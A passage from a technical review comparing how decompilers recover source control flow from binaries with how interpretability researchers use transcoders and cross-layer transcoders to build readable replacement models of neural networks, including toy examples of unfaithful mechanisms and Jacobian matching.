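    if (v == 125) { Q(); return finish(); }
other:
    R();
    return finish();
}
if (v < 2) goto other;
switch (v) {
case 2: P2(); break;
/* cases 3 to 6 are similar */
default: goto other;
}
return finish();
```

dewolf's output is closer to the source than that of Hex-Rays, which follows the machine code more closely. But a programmer could have written the Hex-Rays version by hand, and it could compile to much the same graph, in which case dewolf's answer would be wrong. dewolf's preference for a single `switch` works because programmers often write one and rarely write code like the Hex-Rays version.

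### One graph, three structures

In another example, six decompilers structured the same graph in three ways. Here `x` and `y` stand for the two conditions in the original, and each version continues with the same code.

```c
/* Hex-Rays and Ghidra */
if (x && y) {
    P();
} else {
    Q();
    if (!x) { S(); goto end; }
}
R();
end:

/* SAILR and Binary Ninja */
if (x && y) {
    P();
    R();
} else {
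    Q();
    if (x) R(); else S();
}

/* DREAM and dewolf */
if (x && y) P(); else Q();
if (x) R(); else S();
```

The last version is the shortest, and it needs neither a goto nor copied code. It may also be what the programmer wrote. Since `x` is always true after `P`, a compiler that uses jump threading would skip the second test and produce exactly this graph. But the first version would compile to the same graph without jump threading.

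Behner and colleagues warn that the DREAM version would be wrong if a tested variable changed between tests. In the graph, `R` always follows `P`, but if `P` made `x` false, the DREAM version would run `S` instead. DREAM's usual remedy, saving the result of the first test in an extra variable, would prevent this. The review places the dangerous change in `Q`, but a change there does no harm because all three versions test `x` again after `Q`.

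### Ten decompilers on malware

Behner and colleagues also ran ten decompilers on 1,000 randomly chosen functions from Malpedia, with a five-minute limit per function. In the table, "patterns" means structural analysis, and "regions" means the decompiler can structure any part of the graph that has one entry and one place where execution continues.

| Decompiler | Method | What it uses when no construct fits | Timed out | Failed |
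|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | patterns | gotos | 1.2% | 24.3% |
| Phoenix | patterns | gotos | 20.5% | 10.4% |
| radare2 | patterns | gotos | 0.5% | 22.8% |
| RetDec | patterns | gotos | 1.2% | 36.2% |
| Hex-Rays | patterns | gotos, some copied code | 2.1% | 7.7% |
| SAILR | patterns | gotos, some copied or merged code | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| DREAM | regions | copied conditions, structural variables | 19.5% | 20.8% |
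| dewolf | regions | copied conditions, structural variables | 21.1% | 5.3% |
| rev.ng | regions | copied code, structural variables | 65.8% | 31.6% |
| Binary Ninja | regions | gotos, copied code, copied conditions | 16.1% | 2.6% |

Hex-Rays produced output for about 90% of the functions, more than any other decompiler. rev.ng did so for fewer than 3%, but it can only decompile whole binaries, which may have caused extra timeouts and failures.

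Phoenix, SAILR and DREAM timed out at almost the same rate, although they structure code very differently. All three ran as Python programs, so their timeouts probably had more to do with the implementation than with the structuring algorithms.

Behner and colleagues compared the decompilers' output on the 533 functions that at least eight of them could handle. DREAM and dewolf removed the gotos but tended to produce more complex code. Binary Ninja produced fewer gotos than Hex-Rays and Ghidra with little added complexity. Behner and colleagues attribute this to its wider choice of devices and recommend that future algorithms allow all four devices.

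The test could not show which decompiler came closest to the source, because Malpedia has no source code to compare with. It also did not check whether the output was correct.

### Choosing the most likely source

Basque and colleagues had found in 2024 that SAILR's output sometimes scored as far from the source even when SAILR had reversed every optimisation that caused a goto. They attribute this partly to their approximate distance measure and partly to choices that are "ultimately undecidable", such as whether a block belongs to a loop body. In computer science, a question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. For `report`, the question can't be settled because the binary doesn't contain the answer. Extra computing time would help with the search that Behner and colleagues describe, but it wouldn't supply this missing information.

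Basque and colleagues describe rare cases in which several optimisations together produce a graph that happens to match a standard pattern. The decompiler then prints tidy code without gotos, and nothing in the output shows that its structure differs from the source. They suggest using machine learning to predict the most suitable structure from the graph and its context.

Bayes' rule shows what such a prediction can rest on. The probability that a binary $b$ came from source $s$ is

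$$P(s \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(b)}.$$

If the compiler and its settings are known, $P(b \mid s)$ is 1 for every source that compiles to $b$ and 0 for every other source. For two sources that both compile to $b$, this leaves

$$\frac{P(s_1 \mid b)}{P(s_2 \mid b)} = \frac{P(s_1)}{P(s_2)}.$$

The binary rules out every source that doesn't compile to it, but the choice among the rest depends only on how often programmers write each one. If nine out of ten programmers would write `report_after` rather than `report_inside`, the best guess is always `report_after`, which is wrong whenever the programmer wrote `report_inside`. The rest of the program can improve the guess, for example if its author prefers one style elsewhere, but this too is evidence about the author's habits.

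### Predicting the skeleton of the source

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling is a Necessity*, trained a small language model, CodeT5, to predict the source's control flow directly from the decompiled function. They started from over 80,000 pairs of decompiled and source functions. The compiled versions included optimised code and code scrambled by four obfuscation methods. CodeT5 outputs a skeleton of the source, such as `for (...) { if (cond) { } else { } }`. A larger language model then writes the full function from a prompt containing the skeleton and suggestions from a database of common differences between decompiled code and source.

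A test of ReSource on 700 functions not used in training compared the sequence of control-flow keywords in its output with the sequence in the source. ReSource scored 0.72 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. FidelityGPT, a rival system without a skeleton predictor, also scored 0.72.

The other test checked whether the output resembled its own source function more than it resembled other functions. A program searched 10,853 source functions for the five that looked most similar to the output. The table shows how often the right one was among them.

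| Version of ReSource | All functions | Flattened control flow | O3 optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83% | 84% | 83% |
| Without the skeleton | 81% | 81% | 79% |
| Without the suggestions | 81% | 86% | 70% |
| Without either | 76% | 67% | 68% |

The skeleton helped most with flattened control flow, an obfuscation that turns a function into something like the dispatch loop from the section on goto theorems. Used on its own, it raised the success rate from 67% to 86%. At O3 it added only two points, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to optimisation leaving more of the structure intact.

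Flattening hides the original control flow but doesn't delete it, because the numbers assigned to the state variable still determine which step comes next. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to use evidence still in the binary, rather than from guessing between sources that compile to the same code.

Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the predicted skeleton was right, and neither test shows it. A search can find the right function even when the output has the wrong kind of loop. Zhou and colleagues also didn't run the recovered code, so some of it may behave differently from the original.

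### Checking guesses against the binary

*Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) describes a system that checks its guesses by recompiling them. The system gives Ghidra's output to a language model trained on about 1.35 million pairs of decompiled and source functions. The model writes 32 candidates, and the system discards those that don't compile. If a candidate compiles to the original bytes, the system chooses it. Otherwise, a second model compares the candidates' machine code with the original and picks the one most likely to behave the same.

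The table shows the results for open-source functions that GCC compiled at O2, with the names removed from the binaries. The Ghidra column uses an improved export that adds missing declarations.

| | Ghidra | Decaf, one candidate | Decaf, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 80.3% | 59.1% | 83.9% |
| Recompiles to the original bytes | 40.8% | 38.0% | 70.9% |
| Average text distance from the source | 70.7% | 59.2% | 55.5% |

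A text distance of 0% means an identical copy. Decaf's chosen versions are correct only slightly more often than Ghidra's, but they match the original bytes far more often and look more like the source.

Even the exact matches differ considerably from the source. Suppose all the outputs that missed the original bytes had the maximum distance of 100%. The matching outputs would still need an average distance of at least

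$$\frac{55.5 - 29.1}{0.709} \approx 37\%$$

to produce the overall average. Much of this distance comes from names and types, so it doesn't show how often the control flow was wrong. But the binary offers no further evidence against these versions, since they compile to the same bytes.

In one example, the original function looks for two whole numbers with a given product and stores them in an array, using a `while (1)` loop with several `break`s. Decaf's version behaves correctly, but its loop has a compound condition, and it handles the product 1 separately before the loop. It also stores the numbers in a `struct` called `image_t`, with fields named `cols` and `rows`, although nothing in the original source mentions images. The model presumably learned that code which splits an area into two factors often deals with image sizes.

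Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that many source programs can compile to the same binary, and they see this as a reason to use language models, which can learn how likely each source is. The standard way of scoring these models largely ignores this ambiguity. According to Shimane and colleagues, 89 of 116 machine-learning studies of decompilation compare the output with a reference answer. If that reference is the original source, the score penalizes equally valid alternatives and rewards models for learning common coding habits.

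The habits come from the training data. *Decompile-Bench* (2025), for example, contains two million pairs of binary and source functions from GitHub projects. Such data is plentiful but comes mainly from programmers who publish their code. Shypula and colleagues don't claim that Decaf will work on malware, which is probably rare in their data. Nobody has similar data showing which explanation is usually right when several fit the same neural network.

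Decaf's check also depends on knowing the compiler. When the candidates were recompiled with Clang instead of GCC, none matched the original bytes, and the share of chosen candidates that passed the tests fell from 83.9% to 70.5%.

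## Replacement models and the question of mechanistic faithfulness, 2022 to 2025

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps a neural network takes to produce its outputs. They compared this work to reverse engineering software even before they had replacement models, which are readable copies of a network. At first the comparison helped them decide what to look for inside a network. Once they had replacement models, they also had to ask whether a copy works the same way as the original.

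### How the comparison with reverse engineering began

In a 2022 essay, Olah compared a network's parameters to a program's binary to explain how researchers might understand a network that has far too many possible inputs to study them all. Programs also have too many inputs, but reverse engineers come to understand large ones because the code is finite and describes what happens on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, so in principle researchers could read them in the same way.

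A line of code such as `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` represent. Reverse engineers start with unlabelled memory and have to divide it into variables themselves. In a neural network, the counterpart of a variable is a neuron or a direction in activation space, and Olah suggests that the central task is finding units that people can understand. Neurons with several unrelated meanings make this harder, and Olah likens them to a program with a strange memory layout.

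Later that year the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering, how people do it in practice. Nanda published notes from the call as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022). Yona explained that reverse engineers rarely aim to turn a whole program back into source code, which Nanda had assumed was the goal, and that doing so would waste a lot of time. An experienced reverse engineer guesses what the program does, finds the part that matters and reads just enough to test the guess. For example, if code that handles images does a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is unusual in other code, it is probably decompressing them.

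Yona also recommended that, when several implementations could produce the same behaviour, the reverse engineer ask which one a programmer would probably have chosen. This is the reasoning behind the Bayesian calculation in the previous section. A major difference between the two fields, according to the notes, is that software usually stores its inputs in standard ways, whereas finding out how a network represents anything takes a lot of work.

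Florian Magin, who had worked on automated reverse engineering for three years, commented that Yona's account left out how much reverse engineers now depend on tools. IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja, which build on decades of engineering, analyse a binary automatically, sometimes for hours, before anyone starts reading it. Magin thought interpretability would need similar automation to cope with large models. Such a tool might recognise a complicated piece of a network as a known operation and replace it with one labelled node, as reverse engineers do with an optimised `strcpy`. Magin expected this to be harder in networks, because a compiler often keeps a function in one place and calls it from elsewhere, while a network probably has to repeat the operation everywhere it is used.

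Transcoders automate part of this work. People wrote most of decompilers' structuring rules, but a transcoder learns its units in training, so those units depend on the training objective.

### What training rewards

Transcoders grew out of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations at one point in a network using a small number of active features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Templeton and three colleagues described a variation that instead predicts the activations at a later point, such as an MLP's output from its input. Dunefsky and colleagues then explored this idea in detail.

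They train a transcoder to minimise the following loss. As in the background section, $h$ is the MLP's input, $z$ is the list of feature activations and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's output.

$$L(h) = \underbrace{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the two outputs. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researchers choose. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the output less accurate.

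This loss depends on the original MLP only through its output, so no term rewards the transcoder for using the network's own steps. Two transcoders with the same outputs and the same total activation have the same loss, even if one copies the MLP's neurons and the other computes the outputs differently. Dunefsky and colleagues call the first term the "faithfulness loss", but it measures only how closely the outputs match.

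The sparsity penalty also influences which mechanism the transcoder learns. It favours a description with few active features, even where the network itself uses many neurons at once. A rule against gotos similarly favours certain structures in a decompiler's output, whatever the source looked like.

In return, researchers get much simpler connections between layers. Suppose feature $i$ writes the vector $d_i$ and a feature $j$ in a later layer reads along the vector $e_j$. On a given token, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

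$$z_i \, (d_i \cdot e_j).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the input. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is a fixed number computable from the transcoders' weights. The original MLPs have no such fixed number, because the effect of one direction on another depends on which neurons are active.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from these connections. They picked features at random from a transcoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model, and tried to work out what each one responded to without reading the text that activated it. One feature received input from earlier features for semicolons, years, surnames and opening brackets. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the text that activated it confirmed this. Researchers can therefore use the connections to predict when a transcoder feature will be active,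 but this does not show that the network has its own unit for such semicolons.

Dunefsky and colleagues were similarly careful about a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while the original MLP needed many more neurons to do as well. They concluded that the features suggest a simple way the layer may approximately work.

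### Representation and computation

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that the move to transcoders was a bigger change than researchers realised at the time. Sparse autoencoders model what a layer represents. If the features are understandable and add up to the activations, they validly describe what the activations contain. Another set of features might be more useful, but the first set isn't misleading.

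Transcoders model what a layer computes. A transcoder's description of the layer can be easy to understand and fit the data but still be wrong, because it may reach the right outputs by a different mechanism, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list. This matters because the two mechanisms may disagree on inputs unlike the training data.

Ameisen and colleagues had similarly warned a few months earlier that even a replacement with no error on its training data could have learned a fundamentally different function. To measure mechanistic faithfulness, they change some activations in the replacement, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the effects. Researchers can run this test, but it doesn't directly show whether the replacement and the network perform the same steps.

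Still, learning the computation may be a better way to find a network's real units than learning the representation. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model where they could check this. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones contribute to the output for any token. Each MLP's output is therefore a sparse sum of known vectors, which is what both methods are supposed to find.

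Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. For each neuron, they found the feature whose output vector pointed in the most similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder.

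The transcoder's error in predicting the MLP's output was only about 1% of the output's variation. But a cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so on average its features were well away from the real units. Rarely active neurons may account for some of this gap, because the transcoder can miss them and add little error.

### A layer that computes absolute values

Olah's toy model shows in detail how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism. He calls the note presenting it very preliminary and asks readers to treat its results like those a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting. The example is still useful because it is small enough to check by hand.

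The original layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns their absolute values. It needs two ReLU neurons for each number, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i$ is 0.8, the first neuron gives 0.8 and the second gives 0. If $x_i$ is $-0.8$, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.8. Each output depends only on its own input.

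In the training data, most inputs are zero and the rest are random numbers between $-1$ and 1. Olah trained transcoders on this layer with a sparsity penalty that rises quickly when a feature becomes active and then levels off, so it roughly counts active features. The transcoders recovered the two units for each input almost exactly. The loss did not require this, but in this case the original mechanism was also a good sparse solution.

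Olah then repeated one input many times in the training data:

$$p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots]$$

When this point made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds the following to the output:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(k\, (p \cdot x) - b).$$

Here $p \cdot x$ is the sum of the first three inputs, and $k$ and $b$ are numbers set by training. With a suitable $b$, the feature is active only when that sum is large, and it then writes to the first three outputs together. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The three ordinary features for positive inputs also changed and were no longer active on $p$.

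The original layer has no unit for $p$ and processes it like any other input. A replacement with such a unit is like a decompiled function that has a special case for one common argument when neither the source nor the binary has one.

### The repeated point and its neighbours

A transcoder with made-up weights shows what this does to the outputs. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses only the first three inputs and assumes that none is negative. The ordinary features are

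$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3),$$

which writes to the first output, and two similar features $f_2$ and $f_3$ for the other outputs. The datapoint feature, with $k = 1$ and $b = 2$, is

$$d = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2),$$

and it writes its value to all three outputs.

On the repeated point, $f_1$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 0.6 - 0.6) = 0$, and $f_2$ and $f_3$ are also 0. The datapoint feature is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the output is $(1, 1, 1)$, which is correct. The table compares this transcoder with one that copies the original layer.

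| Input | Correct output | Output with the datapoint feature | Active features in the faithful copy | Active features with the datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0.9) | (1, 1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The outputs in the first two rows are perfect. In the third row, the last input is slightly lower and all three outputs fall, whereas the original layer would change only the third output. In the last row, the first two outputs are less than half of what they should be.

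Such errors add little to the training loss if the inputs that cause them are rare. When most inputs are zero, two of these three numbers are rarely positive together except on the repeated point.

### Two conditions for a datapoint feature

Olah identifies two necessary conditions for a transcoder to memorise a point that the original layer treats like any other. The training data must repeat the point, and the loss must penalise active features.

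A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each active feature costs $s$, and a fraction $r$ of the training examples are the repeated point. The faithful copy has three active features on that point, while the memorising transcoder has one. Memorising therefore reduces the average penalty by about

$$r \times (3s - s) = 2rs.$$

Memorising saves nothing without a sparsity penalty, because $s$ is then zero. If there is no repetition, $r$ is close to zero and the saving is too small to make up for errors elsewhere. When Olah varied both settings, their product determined whether datapoint features appeared, which is consistent with this calculation.

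To detect these features, Olah measures how strongly a feature writes in the direction of $p$ on the repeated point, then subtracts the feature's largest contribution to any one of the three outputs. Negative results count as zero. The datapoint feature in the example writes $(1, 1, 1)$ and scores $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 0.73. A feature that writes only $(1, 0, 0)$ scores zero.

This test works because Olah knows which point the data repeats and what the original layer does. In a language model, a datapoint feature could be correct, because Olah expects real networks to memorise some of their training data, and a faithful transcoder should show this. So researchers can't tell from a feature that responds to one well-known passage whether the network memorised the passage or only the transcoder did. They would have to test the original network, for example with slightly altered versions of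 the passage. They can do this because they still have the network, whereas a malware analyst usually has no source code to check.

### Comparing responses to small changes

The third row of the table suggests a remedy. The two mechanisms agree on the repeated point but respond differently to small changes around it. A layer's Jacobian records these responses. It is a table with one row for each output and one column for each input, and each entry shows how fast that output changes with that input. For the first three inputs and outputs in the example, the Jacobians at $p$ are

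$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original, each output responds only to its own input. In the transcoder, it responds equally to all three.

Olah proposes adding a penalty for this difference to the loss, which is known as Jacobian matching:

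$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2.$$

The formula squares the difference in each entry and adds the results. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty at $p$ is 6 even though the reconstruction error there is zero. When Olah trained with this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the three inputs in $p$ remained slightly different from the original units.

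Calculating full Jacobians for a language model would take a lot of computation. One MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 inputs and 2,560 outputs, so its Jacobian has over 6.5 million entries for every token. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. Averaged over many random vectors, this gives the same penalty up to a constant factor, and standard training software can calculate it efficiently.

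One might think of comparing the weights directly. But the same layer can have many different weights. Reordering its neurons changes nothing, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. The Jacobian is unaffected by such changes. For a ReLU layer it is

$$J(x) = \sum_{i \text{ active}} w^{\text{out}}_i \, (w^{\text{in}}_i)^{\top},$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_i$ and $w^{\text{out}}_i$ are the input and output weights of neuron $i$. It therefore combines the weights with information about which neurons are active together.

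Olah makes this argument only for a single layer. Jacobian matching still compares behaviour, both on each training input and around it. Two long computations could respond identically to every small change and still take different steps, just as `sum_loop` and `sum_formula` do while agreeing on every input. The method gives more evidence about mechanism in a single ReLU layer, which has no intermediate steps.

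### Getting around the penalty, and matching too well

Training can sometimes reduce the Jacobian penalty without fixing the mechanism. Olah found that transcoders can learn features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. For example, consider the feature

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(100x_1 - 99.99)$$

with an output weight of 0.01. When $x_1$ is 1, its activation is only 0.01 and it adds just 0.0001 to the output. But its slope is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, the same as that of an ordinary feature. A transcoder could keep its datapoint feature and use several features like this to correct the slopes at $p$.

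The standard sparsity penalty for this feature is a hundredth of the penalty for an ordinary feature with an activation of 1. The penalty that roughly counts active features reduces the advantage of this trick. Olah also suggests penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which depends on its input weights multiplied by its output weights. In the example that product is 1, so the steep feature would be penalised as much as an ordinary one.

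Olah also argues that a perfect match may be undesirable in real networks because of superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons shared with other features. Korznikov and colleagues produced something like superposition by training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs with 8,192. Each original neuron was spread mainly over about 20 of the new ones, and each new neuron drew mainly on about 150 of the originals.

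Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons. When it is active, the network's Jacobian contains one strong response that belongs to the feature. Olah expects it also to contain nine weak responses that belong to other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce these side effects of sharing neurons too, so a closer match is desirable only up to a point, which Olah doesn't specify.

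### Measurements on language models

In Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of transcoders are far from those of the original MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 at one layer, where 1 is a perfect match. Features that closely track a single neuron reached about 0.3 on their own, while the rest reached only about 0.05.

Superposition and sparsity could each explain part of the gap. Each active feature adds one simple pattern of responses to the Jacobian, so a transcoder with 50 active features can't reproduce a layer in which thousands of neurons respond at once. But this limit doesn't explain why the features that don't track a neuron contribute so little.

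Training seems to partly determine what the features that are not neuron-like look like. In one of the two training methods that Shabalin and Piotrowski used, these features stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while the neuron-like features moved away completely. This helps explain why the features that are not neuron-like vary between training runs. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared when training began from a different random start. The original layer has 20,480 units, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A feature that appears in only one run is weak evidence about the network, much as the number of loops in DREAM's output is weak evidence about the source.

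In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the Jacobians of transcoders for an 18-layer model became less faithful as the transcoders grew. They tried replacing the MLP with units that each apply a small matrix to the input instead of writing one fixed vector. With the same number of active units, these units matched the original Jacobian substantially better. The researchers call the work preliminary and note that some of the new units are hard to interpret.

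Lindsey and colleagues were partly motivated by a real case that resembles the toy model. Transcoders modeled addition as a lookup table, with features for specific facts such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". A complete table needs an entry for each of the 100 pairs of final digits. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can add them. Lindsey and colleagues call the lookup table accurate in some sense but say it misses important structure.

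Olah asks both whether a transcoder captures the true mechanism and whether it describes that mechanism in the simplest way. The dispatch loop from the section on goto theorems fails only the second test, because it performs the original actions in the original order but is hard to read. A formula that replaces a loop fails the first, however readable it is. Olah considers the first concern more serious, since a clumsy description takes more effort to read but can still be true. It isn't clear which test the lookup table fails.

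However, transcoders sometimes do capture the network's own units for addition. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for these neurons in three transcoders and found features that closely matched them. Removing those features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing the contributions of a group of less similar features had no strong effect.

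### Matching the network after every layer

Olah also gives a reason to expect that a replacement model's mechanisms can't diverge very far from the original's. Researchers replace the model one step at a time, and each transcoder has to predict the network's actual state after its layer. Two different sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list, but if their memory also had to match after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm.

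A replacement that matches the original's intermediate results must pass through the same states, but it can get from one to the next differently. For `n = 4`, `sum_loop` has running totals of 1, 3, 6 and 10, while `sum_formula` goes directly to 10. A replacement for `sum_loop` that had to match every running total couldn't skip to the end, but it could still calculate each total with the formula, using $i(i+1)/2$ in round $i$ instead of adding $i$ to the previous total.

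A transcoder has only one layer of features between its input and its output, so it can't run a long alternative algorithm within a step. The datapoint feature still appeared in the absolute-value model's transcoder, which had to match the output of the model's only layer directly. Matching the model layer by layer therefore makes large differences in the overall algorithm unlikely, but it doesn't prevent special cases inside a layer.

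Ameisen and colleagues likewise hope that matching every layer and training on varied data will reduce the problem, but they don't treat either as a guarantee. Matching every layer is the strongest constraint when each transcoder predicts only its own layer's output. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint because a feature in an early layer can contribute to the outputs of many later layers.

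## Multi-step computation collapsed into one step by cross-layer transcoders, 2025 and 2026

A cross-layer transcoder can misrepresent a computation that spans several layers, whereas the transcoder in Olah's absolute-value example went wrong within a single layer. One early feature can supply a result that the network computes in several steps. The replacement can then have the right values at every layer but leave out how one value led to the next.

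### Why features write to several layers

Ameisen and colleagues introduced cross-layer transcoders into circuit tracing, their method for following a network's computation from feature to feature. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. The transcoder computes

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

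JumpReLU returns its input if the input is above a learned threshold, and 0 otherwise. The entries of $a^\ell$ are the feature activations in layer $\ell$. The second formula predicts the MLP's output in layer $\ell$ by adding contributions from the features in that layer and all earlier ones. A per-layer transcoder has only the term with $\ell' = \ell$. A cross-layer feature in layer 3 has a single activation but a separate output vector for each layer from 3 to the last.

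In many models, values in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so information written early becomes relatively faint unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders represent each repetition with a separate feature, which the cross-layer design can avoid. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. On a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

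Shorter paths are easier to read. They are also less likely to break, since a researcher can't trace a chain past a feature that the transcoder failed to learn. But in the per-layer version of the Copenhagen example, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer version doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the network really works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful.

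### Checking a circuit by changing the network

Ameisen and colleagues trace a circuit by drawing an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the correction terms and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node directly contributes to another. They then remove the less influential nodes, usually keeping about a tenth of the total.

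For `36+59=`, the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in the network itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was that of 9 plus 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

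In a broader check on 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured how the later features changed. The graph's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. They also tested mechanistic faithfulness by comparing how the replacement and the network responded to the same change. One layer later, the responses had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Per-layer transcoders scored about the same on direction, so this test doesn't show that either kind of transcoder is more faithful.

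Two aspects of the method limit what the case studies can confirm. First, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features together and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect. Second, some effects are almost certain to appear. Suppose the graph indicates that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a word more likely. Suppressing A will suppress B nearly automatically, because the experiment changes B's inputs. The informative result is whether C and the word's probability also change.

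The graphs can also miss a step because they take the attention patterns as given, a limitation unrelated to cross-layer features. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

### A network with two known steps

In a language model nobody knows the true steps in advance. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper by Georg Lange and colleagues listed at the machine-learning conference ICML, avoids this problem with a small network whose weights they set by hand. It has two MLP layers and no attention, and computes

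$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

Each input is either 1 for true or $-1$ for false. XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when `a` differs from `b` and `c` differs from `d`.

The first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1). \end{aligned}$$

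If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If the two are swapped, $f$ is 1 instead, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for `c` and `d`. The second layer has a single neuron that combines these results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

| Inputs | How many of the 16 | $e + f + g + h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 0 |
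| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The four inputs, the four intermediate values and the result each have their own place in the residual stream. The network therefore has no superposition that could make its units hard to find.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, with up to 32 features in each layer, and per-layer transcoders on all 16 inputs. Both kinds reproduced each layer's output perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer also had the right mechanism, since it read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and was active only when the expression was true.

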